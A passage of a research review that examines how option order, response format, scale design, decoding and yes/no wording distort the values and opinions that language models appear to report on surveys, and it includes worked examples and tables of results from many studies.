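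Reversing the options also moved "Don't know" from the end of the list to the beginning, which gives a second test of recency. The share of "Don't know" and unusable replies fell from 19% to 2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 40% to 8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model. On questions about elections, Qwen's share had been 91%, which the researchers thought might reflect restrictions on sensitive topics. But reversing the options lowered it to 34%, so much of the apparent reluctance seems to have depended on the position of "Don't know".

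Position alone may not have caused the recency effect. In the study's table of examples, each number moves with its answer, so "1 = Very important" is still number 1 at the bottom of the list, but in the main text the numbers stay in place and "Very important" changes from 1 to 5. If the numbers did stay in place, a preference for high numbers would produce the same result as a preference for the last option.

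The other changes had smaller or less consistent effects on the direction of the answers. Adding a middle option to a four-option scale moved every model's average closer to the centre, by 0.16 to 0.53 of a point. Adding one to a ten-option scale moved some models towards the centre and others away from it. Removing "Don't know" had no consistent effect, and the plea not to refuse led the two Chinese models to refuse slightly more often. Most models' answers were also less stable on ten-point scales than on shorter ones.

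*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a later edition of the study, which found recency in almost all of its 18 models over 334,800 interviews.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare the effect to recency (favoring later options) in spoken surveys, even though models receive text, and people reading text usually show primacy (favoring earlier options). The similarity may be superficial. A preference for "A" because it starts many sentences has no obvious human counterpart, and Kandlinger and colleagues found primacy in base models. The direction of the effect varies too much between models and tasks for researchers to subtract a standard amount from every score.

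### Averaging over both orders

Counterbalancing means asking the same item with the options in each order and combining the answers. Suppose a model choosing between a statement about tradition and one about independence picks the tradition statement 70% of the time when that statement comes first and 40% when it comes second.

counterbalanced estimate = (70 + 40) / 2 = 55%

position effect = 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points

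The model leans slightly towards tradition, but an option gains 30 points when it is listed first rather than second. A researcher who used only one order would have reported a clear preference for tradition or for independence, depending on the order.

In the same figures, the model picks the first option 70% of the time when that option is tradition and 60% of the time when it is independence, an average of 65%. If the first option is always labelled A, the A-bias is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, but the researcher would need to move the letters to find out whether the model was following the letter or the position.

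The average can hide a lot, as some other invented models show:

| Model | Picks tradition when first | Picks tradition when second | Counterbalanced estimate | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| Evenly divided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Always picks the last option | 0% | 100% | 50% | −100 points |

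Three of these models have an estimate of 50%. The evenly divided model chooses each answer half the time in either order. The models that always follow position choose the same answer every time in a given order, and their estimate is 50% only because it averages the two orders. It would be wrong to report that they value tradition and independence equally. The near-uniform averages that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found could also come from either pattern, so researchers should report the position effect along with the estimate.

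Simple averaging also assumes that position adds and subtracts the same number of points, which can't be true near the ends of the scale. If a model picks tradition 99% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 74.5%. But position may instead multiply the odds, which are 99 to 1 in one order and 1 to 1 in the other. Their geometric mean is about 9.9 to 1, or 91%. For the original example, this method gives 55.5%, practically the same as before. The choice of method matters when a model is nearly certain in one order and not in the other.

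A consistent position bias may leave the ranking of a model's values unchanged on a rating scale, but it can change the ranking in a forced choice. If a questionnaire usually lists tradition first, a model that favours first options will appear to value tradition more than it does.

### What counterbalancing costs

Two options have only two possible orders, but k options have k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Full permutation uses all of them. Cyclic permutation uses only k orders by moving the first option to the end each time, so four options appear as 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123.

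| Number of options | Orders in full permutation | Orders in cyclic permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 |

For a question with four options, cyclic permutation rotates the list through four orders, so that each option appears in every position once. This is enough to cancel a steady position bias, but not the effects of neighbouring options, since option 2 still comes straight after option 1 in three of the four orders. Full permutation uses all 24 orders. For 62 such questions with 25 repetitions per order, a single order takes 1,550 prompts, cyclic permutation 6,200 and full permutation 37,200.

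Moving the letters as well as the answers multiplies the number of prompts. Four options have 24 × 24 = 576 combinations of order and labels, or 16 if the researcher only rotates both. Even without moving the letters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to limit themselves to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the price.

Zheng and colleagues offer a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It rearranges the options on a small sample of questions, estimates the model's preference for each letter, and removes that preference from the answers to the remaining questions. This worked well on their benchmarks, and the estimates transferred across subjects. It may work less well where position is the main problem, because they found position bias to be less regular than letter bias.

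The options on a rating scale have a natural order, so researchers usually reverse them rather than shuffle them. This requires no extra runs if they split the repetitions they had already planned between the two directions, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does. But reversing a five-point scale leaves the third option in third place, so it can't correct for a preference for the middle.

When the answer options are reversed, it also matters whether the numbers move with the words. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares models with human respondents, keeps the numbers in place and reverses the words next to them. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, describes the same procedure. A preference for the number 5 then favours one end of the scale in half the prompts and the other end in the rest, so averaging the two versions cancels it along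 with the position bias. If each number moved with its words, a preference for 5 would favour the same answer in both versions, and averaging would leave it in the score.

### The order of the questions

The order of the questions can also affect the answers, and counterbalancing the options does not correct for this. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when they were asked about him first, and 57% did when they were asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

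But the share of people who gave the two politicians different answers hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. This pattern is called the QQ equality (short for "quantum question", after the mathematical model that predicts it), and earlier researchers found that it held closely across 72 sets of human data.

Kang tested the equality on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 18 pairs of questions. For each pair, Kang asked one question, entered each possible answer into the conversation in turn, and measured the probabilities for the next question. The equality failed on 13 pairs. But on 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at most of the points measured, so there was little variation to test.

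Kang also ran 13 of the pairs twice, swapping which answer was A and which was B. For four of them, the swap alone changed whether the equality held. On such questions, the model can give a nearly certain answer under each labelling and still appear divided when the two results are averaged. The result comes from a single model, but it shows why a high probability for one answer is poor evidence of a firm opinion.

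Shuffling the questions and averaging has the same weakness as averaging over the options. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), which repeats an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, points out that a pooled result combines two different conversations. If the two orders give different estimates, the pooled figure isn't a stable property of the model. The same applies to long questionnaires, such as the 57 portraits that Rozen and colleagues put in a single prompt, where each answer can depend on earlier portraits and answers.

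## How much does the response format change the values a model reports?

Changing the response format can change the question itself, which reversing a list of options does not. A rating measures how much a model values tradition, while a forced choice shows whether it values tradition more than independence. Both answers can be accurate even when they seem to conflict, so a difference between formats isn't always an artifact.

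### The number of points

The number of points on a scale affects how people rate things, but according to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the evidence on whether more points are better is inconclusive.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 600 pairs of cover letters. The letters in a pair had the same content but expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models stated which letter they preferred on scales of 4, 5 and 6 points, and the researchers converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1:

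converted rating = (rating − lowest point) / (highest point − lowest point)

The average preference differed between the three scales, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09 depending on the cultural dimension. The difference was statistically significant on five of the six dimensions.

Some of this could come from the conversion. Suppose a model always picks the mildest answer in favour of one letter.

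| Scale | Mildest favourable answer | Converted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 points | 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 points | 4 | 0.60 |

The standard deviation of these three numbers is 0.06, about as large as the effects Khan and colleagues report, although the model has the same mild preference throughout.

Scales with more options may also make answers less repeatable. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models each question ten times. Some questions were the portraits of the 40-item PVQ, which have six answer options, and others were everyday dilemmas that offered two values to choose between. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the answer changed at least once.

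| Model | Six-option portraits | Two-option dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.6 |

Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options explains the gap. But this measure counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 6, and the dilemmas are more concrete than the portraits. Mistral-7B never changed a rating when the prompt stayed the same, but after small changes to the prompt, only about 21% of its ratings matched the originals.

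### A middle option

People often use the midpoint of a scale to express neutrality. Models can behave very differently from people here, and from one another.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Their prompts made the model choose, for example, between saving lives in one country and in another. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in the same way, presenting each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, the model chose it every time.

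Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the way researchers ask. But the results would also fit a weak preference. Someone who likes tea slightly more than coffee may say "no preference" when that is an option and "tea" when it isn't. GPT-4o might also tend to choose the middle option. A control question with an obvious answer, such as whether to save ten lives or one in the same country, would help rule out that tendency.

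*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) found almost the opposite in three small models. The models read short stories that don't reveal, for example, whether the boy or the girl is bad at maths, then rated their agreement with a statement about one of them. The midpoint would have been a sensible answer, but the models used it less than people typically do. Their ratings often went to both extremes and still averaged out near neutral, just as equal numbers of 1s and 5s have the same average as all 3s.

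### Labels

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found that people's answers moved towards the positive end when a seven-point scale was numbered from −3 to +3 instead of from 1 to 7. The negative numbers apparently made the low end seem more extreme.

Models can react to even smaller changes. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found that near-synonymous labels such as "somewhat important" and "moderately important" drew different answers. Changing "important" to "not important" or "unimportant" in a question about family also led to different answers. Johnson tested early Google models from 2022, so we can infer little about the size of the effect in current models. Johnson also proposes a more general remedy, which is to average over several wordings of the question and then correct for the model's bias towards particular labels.

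Khan and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed only whether the model had to reply with a number ("2") or the text of the option ("Rather important"). They used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The change often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that a model could appear to move from one culture to another because it replied in words instead of numbers.

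The true shifts may be larger still. The published formula multiplies each average by its share of the answers before subtracting:

effect = |w₁ × average₁ − w₂ × average₂|

If both formats have the same number of answers, each weight is 0.5, so the formula gives half the actual difference. An effect of 0.114 would then mean an actual difference of 0.228.

In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their own ability, confidence and effort on a task, either from 1 to 10 or with ten ordered phrases. The results are much more reassuring, since the two versions agreed strongly on all the ratings related to competence, especially in larger models. Models may have more information to draw on when they rate a task in front of them than when they are asked how important religion is.

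### Agreement scales

Many surveys ask respondents whether they agree with a statement, while others offer answer options that fit the question. The two formats can bring out different response styles in people, as Smith and colleagues found when they compared agree-disagree statements with Schwartz's portraits.

Merzlyakova and colleagues rewrote 158 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys so that models rated their agreement with a separate statement for each option. One original question asked whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest, or whether there is no difference. Mistral-7B's answers were closest to Americans' in multiple choice but furthest from them on the agreement scales, while the reverse was true for Gemma-3-12B.

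The scoring may explain part of this reversal. Suppose a model strongly favors the answer "no difference". In multiple choice, it picks that answer 100% of the time. On a five-point agreement scale, it might rate that answer 5 and the other two 2. The researchers convert such ratings to a range from 0 to 1, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.25, then divide by the total so that they add up to 100%. The same preference becomes 67%, 17% and 17%, which looks more like a divided population. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that the agreement scales match people better partly for this reason.

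### Ratings and forced choices

Ratings and forced choices give broadly similar personality profiles of people, although people tend to flatter themselves less on forced choices when the stakes are high. *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (2024) found in simulations that the two formats converge when a test has many items and the forced choices mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements.

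*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rating and forced-choice formats in six models, using the same 120 personality statements. In the rating format, the model rated how similar each statement was to itself on a scale from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice format, it ranked sets of three statements about different traits, matched for how desirable they sound. The researchers presented each set in all six possible orders.

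They calculated a consistency index for each format. For ratings, it compares the average score from forward-keyed statements with the average from reverse-keyed ones after flipping:

rating consistency = 1 − (average gap between the two / 7)

For forced choices, the index is based on how often two statements kept the same order in the model's answers when the researchers rearranged the set. The last column below converts the rating index back into points.

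| Model | Forced-choice consistency | Rating consistency | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 | 0.333 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 | 1.9 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 2.1 |

The two indexes measure different things, so forced choice may not be better even though it looks better for five of the six models. The forced-choice index can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked the statements at random would score about 0.66. On the rating index, a model that answered 4 to everything would get a perfect 1. The gaps are more informative than the indexes. Llama's gap of 4.7 points, out of a possible 6, suggests that it gave many statements and their opposites nearly the same rating.

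The models' overall profile was similar in both formats. They scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, in the middle on openness, and lower on extraversion and neuroticism. But conscientiousness was clearly ahead of agreeableness only in the forced choices, where extraversion also scored much lower. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the models were less extraverted, because a statement that a model would rate 5 out of 7 still comes last in a forced choice if it would rate the other two 6.

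The order of traits within a model was similar in both formats, but comparisons between models were less stable. GPT-3.5-turbo differed from the other models in the ratings but resembled them in the forced choices.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, also kept its pattern when the response format changed. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had it play 50 fictional characters and choose between three strategies for handling an emotional situation. When they replaced the choice with a rating from 1 to 5, every significant correlation between personality and strategy kept its direction.

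### Free answers

Closed questions can distort measurements of people's attitudes because the answer someone would have given may not be on the list. A chatbot's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it says in ordinary use, since people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this with the Political Compass Test. Respondents rate their agreement with 62 statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and the test places them on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to models, ten had instructed the model to pick an option. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models tested in the 2024 paper never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose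 no option for about a quarter of the statements. In most invalid replies, the model said it had no opinions and then often argued both sides.

The researchers next added increasingly forceful instructions, the strongest of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under these prompts, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements, while GPT-4 gave hardly any. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompts included threats. A score on the test therefore depends partly on how forceful the instructions are.

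Finally, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B were asked to write freely, for example in a blog post, but still to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so either the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement or the writing task encouraged disagreement.

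These models are now old, but the test is still sensitive to wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased all 62 statements and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between answers to the original and paraphrased versions. Yet in English, the economic scores of four models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points on an axis from −10 to 10. A correlation doesn't register a shift that affects all the answers equally, but such a shift can add up in the total score.

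The general direction of a model's political leaning seems more stable than its exact position. GPT-3.5 and Mistral always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political map across ten wordings of the multiple-choice question, though each moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that David Rozado also found that models' political leanings keep their direction across different tests.

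Merzlyakova and colleagues found that three newer small models still gave more non-committal answers in free text than in multiple choice. Mistral-7B was the most stereotyped of the three in multiple choice and the least stereotyped in free text. The scoring put both non-committal replies and rejections of a stereotype near zero, so a low score doesn't show which one a model gave.

Researchers also have to convert free-text answers into numbers, and they often use another model to do it. Röttger and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that GPT-4 was at least 99% accurate at recognising agreement and disagreement. Assigning a five-point rating is harder. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, reports that Claude chose the expected rating in 87% of test cases and GPT-4o in 83%. Their errors also leaned in one direction, so the rating model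 can add its own response bias.

### Reading off the answer

Even when the question and its format stay the same, researchers can obtain the answer in several ways.

The quickest way to get an answer is to take the next-token probabilities of the answer options and rescale them to sum to 100%, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) does the same with the tokens "1" to "5". Suppose a model's next token is "I" with a probability of 90%, "4" with 6% and "2" with 4%. Rescaling gives 60% for "4" and 40% for "2", although the model would nearly always have written something like "I don't have personal opinions".

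Sequence likelihood uses the probability of the whole answer. In another invented case, a model starts with "Agree" 30% of the time and "Strongly" 40%. After "Strongly", it continues with "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40%.

- Agree: 0.30
- Strongly agree: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24
- Strongly disagree: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

"Strongly" is the most likely first word, but "Agree" is the most likely complete answer. Longer labels tend to get lower probabilities because each extra word multiplies the label's probability by a number below 1.

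Researchers can also let the model write its answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities. If a model gives the answer 1 a probability of 40%, 4 a probability of 35% and 5 a probability of 25%, greedy decoding always returns 1, but the average of many samples is about 3.05. Constrained decoding permits only valid options, so it never records a refusal. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for models that don't reveal their probabilities.

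Asking for reasons first changes the answer in a different way, because the rating then depends on the argument the model has already generated. When Khan and colleagues asked for reasons before ratings of the cover letters, preferences shifted significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions, with effects of 0.28 to 0.77. Changing the number of scale points had much smaller effects.

### Matching the average and missing the pattern

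In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, varying both reasoning and decoding. The models either replied with only a number or first justified it step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows the mean squared difference between their answers and the average American answers, with all scales converted to a 0-to-1 range. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

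| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and the difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral is about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another when its answers are sampled, but further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians under greedy decoding. The order of the models also changes, with Qwen the closest of the four in the first column and the furthest in the third.

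A close match on average can still hide an unusual pattern of answers. People who want a larger role for religion, for example, may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's self-correlation distance measures whether a model's answers go together in the same way:

1. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the answers across people.
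2. Do the same for the model, treating each sampled run of the questionnaire as one respondent.
3. Subtract one table of correlations from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

The published distances are too small to be raw sums for 143 questions, so they must have been rescaled, and only their relative sizes are meaningful. They ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. Mistral matched the American averages better when it reasoned before answering, but its self-correlation distance rose from 1.17 to 1.62. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, as if each run followed a simple stereotype.

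Response style could produce some of these links. If a model favours high numbers in one run and low numbers in the next, its answers will all rise and fall together. Each run was also a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. The distance shows that answers vary differently across runs than across people, but it doesn't show why.

Libovický recommends using reasoning and at least 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten. *Survey Response Generation* (2026), however, found no consistent improvement from reasoning in 32 million simulated answers by ten open-weight models. Of the eight ways of obtaining an answer that it compared, those that restricted the model to valid options matched people best overall. Both studies judge a method by how closely its answers match people's. This makes sense for simulating a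 survey but is a poor test for measuring a model's own values, because the model may really differ from the people surveyed.

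## Do models tend to agree whatever the statement says?

The Political Compass Test and many value questionnaires ask respondents whether they agree with each statement in a list. A model that tends to agree with any statement would seem to hold whatever values the questionnaire describes, and one that tends to disagree would seem to hold none of them.

### Asking the opposite

The usual test for acquiescence is to ask a model about a statement and its reversal in separate conversations. For example, a researcher might ask whether it agrees that "people should keep up their family's customs" and whether it agrees that "people should not keep up their family's customs". A model with a definite view will agree with one and disagree with the other. The researcher repeats this with many statements and counts how often the model agrees with both or disagrees with both.

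If the researcher asks each question many times, the shares of "yes" answers give the same information:

lean towards yes = share of yes to the statement + share of yes to the reversal − 100%

A model that answers "yes" to a statement 80% of the time and to its reversal 50% of the time leans towards "yes" by 30 points (80 + 50 − 100). A model that always answers in favour of customs scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and one that always answers against them also scores 0, so the measure doesn't count a consistent opinion as a lean towards "yes". The researcher estimates the first model's opinion by averaging its "yes" answers to the statement (80%) and its "no" answers to the reversal (50%), which gives 65%.

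Accepting or rejecting both statements can have several causes, though.

| Respondent | "Should keep up" | "Should not keep up" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes customs and answers consistently | Yes | No |
| Agrees with everything | Yes | Yes |
| Likes customs but overlooks the "not" | Yes | Yes |
| Dislikes customs and overlooks the "not" | No | No |
| Thinks each family should decide for itself | No | No |
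| Prefers the word "no" | No | No |

A respondent who thinks each family should decide is neutral and has answered both questions sincerely, which a middle option or a free-text answer would reveal. A respondent who overlooks the "not" says yes twice about things it likes and no twice about things it dislikes, so the researcher needs to include some values the model rejects to distinguish this mistake from a tendency to agree. To detect a preference for the word "no", the researcher can ask "Do you disagree?", so that "no" means agreement, or replace "yes" and "no" with letters.

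### The first tests

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, were the first to look for acquiescence in language models. They tested seven models based on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5 on American opinion questions. One question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the pandemic. The rewritten version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now", with yes and no as the options. Each model answered each version 50 times. A model that chose "more united" 20 times on the original and "yes" 30 times on the rewritten version was counted as shifting 10 answers towards agreement.

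Unlike people, the models did not consistently shift towards agreement. Llama 2 models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers, changed less than the base models. But typos affected them more, so they weren't steadier in general.

Only 176 of the study's 2,578 question pairs dealt with acquiescence, and their wording was ambiguous. Someone who thinks the country is more divided could answer "Wouldn't you agree?" with either yes or no. The study also never included the reverse question, whether the country was more divided, so its results couldn't distinguish agreement with the statement from a preference for "yes".

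A personality test gave a clearer result for models from the same two families. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) used 50 statements rated from 1 to 5, some forward-keyed and some reverse-keyed. The researchers flipped the reverse-keyed answers, then subtracted their average from the forward-keyed average. Someone who always answers 5 scores 4, because their reverse-keyed answers flip to 1. People average about zero, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not statistically significant.

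A tendency to agree can also look like social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that reverse-coding every item roughly halved this bias in GPT-4.

### Legal questions in three languages

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on five models: two Llama models, Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o. The test used nine tasks based on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The models had to decide, for example, whether a contract clause restricted competition or whether a piece of evidence was hearsay. These questions have correct answers and don't measure a model's values.

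Braun asked each of the 7,595 questions in five ways, which makes 37,975 prompts per model. For a clause that is either valid or void, they look like this:

| Phrasing | Question | Answer that means "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this? | Valid |
| Yes–no | Is this clause valid? | Yes |
| Agreement | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes |
| Negated agreement | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Ambiguous |
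| Disagreement | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No |

In English, the models rejected the proposed answer more often when asked to confirm it than when choosing between two options. With the plain yes–no question, rejections rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Braun also reports that "no" became more common in four of the five models under the disagreement phrasing, where "no" means agreement, and concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no" in English, whatever it means. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, for instance, the agreement phrasing reduced rejections by 57% for Gemma and raised them by 268% for Mistral.

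However, the conclusion about "no" depends on a questionable comparison. Under the disagreement phrasing, "no" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, 17% more than its 1,265 "void" answers to the neutral question but 31% fewer than its 2,129 "valid" answers. All five models answered "no" less often than they answered "valid" to the neutral question.

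We can also apply the test from the customs example to Braun's counts, with "Do you agree?" as the statement and "Do you disagree?" as its reversal. The table shows each model's lean towards yes, in percentage points.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +26 | −4 | +27 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +20 | −15 | +17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +28 | +16 | +7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | +34 | +62 |
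| GPT-4o | −2 | 0 | +32 |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" in English and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. This too is weak evidence of acquiescence, because the English instructions always put "Yes" before "No" and the models may have favoured the first option. A model that misread "disagree" as "agree" would also say yes twice. Braun used only one wording for each phrasing, which makes these other explanations hard to rule out.

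### Moral dilemmas

Moral questions are closer to value items. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in three experiments and looked for the cause of the models' biases in a fourth. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

The first experiment compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. This omission bias can look like a preference for "no", because "no" is the passive answer to "Should I act?"

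To separate a tendency to answer "no" from a preference for inaction, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, so its advice depends on the wording.

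The second experiment, with 474 people, found this bias towards "no" in most of the models but not in people. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the exception. The third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. 404 Media reports that the yes–no bias in this experiment was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

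The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases, though the experiment covered only one model family.

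### The word, its position and the verdict

A "yes" can simultaneously reflect a preference for the word itself, for the option that comes first in the instructions, and for giving an affirmative verdict. Only the last is acquiescence in the full sense. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the three in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models answered about 1.35 million prompts based on 20 dilemmas, which came mostly from Cheung and colleagues' materials.

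Huang asked "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action, and listed either "yes" or "no" first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias. It leaned towards "no" by 91 points when "yes" came first and by about 49 points when "no" came first. In the first case, it answered "no" to nearly everything, including both questions about the same action.

effect of the word = (91 + 49) / 2 = 70 points towards "no"

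effect of position = (91 − 49) / 2 = 21 points towards the last option

Huang then replaced the words with letters, telling the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the other way round. Any lean that remains after averaging over the letters and their order must come from the verdict. For Sonnet 4.5, that lean was only 4 points and could have been zero, so the model's apparently strong tendency to disapprove was a preference for a word and a place in the list.

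GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, had almost no lean when the answers were yes and no, so it would have passed an ordinary reversal test. When the answers were letters, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 42 points. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden a tendency to affirm.

Luna's tendency to agree depended on how Huang reversed the question. It was 42 points when Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose". It fell to between 7 and 13 points, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, when Huang asked about the opposite action, as Cheung and colleagues had done in some of their questions. The best evidence of acquiescence in a recent model therefore applies to only one kind of reversal.

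Neutrality doesn't explain these results well. When the models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of the replies committed to one course of action. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but the effect of the word was 70 points in Sonnet 4.5 and 3 in GPT-5.4 mini. Being undecided doesn't create a preference for a word, though it gives an existing preference more influence.

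Huang describes this with a simple model:

probability of endorsing an action = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's opinion from −1 to 1, measured with ratings, and m is the effect of the wording, which is added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. The model answers more decisively when s is smaller, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two versions give probabilities of 73% and 27%, a difference of 46 points. If θ = 0.8, they give 99% and 95%, a difference of 4 points. A questionnaire full of questions on which the model has strong opinions could therefore make it look consistent even if wording biases its answers.

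Reasoning before answering reduced the lean in some models but not others. Sonnet 4.5's overall lean shrank by 70 points, and Luna's lean towards the affirmative verdict fell from 42 points to 22 at high reasoning effort. But GPT-5.4 mini's overall lean grew from 1 point without reasoning to 19 at low effort and 11 at high effort.

Models from 2026 also show a problem with reversed items on rating scales. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) had models stand in for human survey respondents. On a balanced set of items, the typical text-generating model agreed more than people did, by 0.21 of a human standard deviation. "Decision models", which include Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, ranged from 0.27 standard deviations below people to 3.54 above. In most of the decision models that shifted towards agreement, the shift came mainly from the reverse-keyed statements. Every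 model also distinguished forward-keyed from reverse-keyed statements less sharply than people did, which would fit either acquiescence or poor handling of reversed wording.

### Why would a model lean either way?

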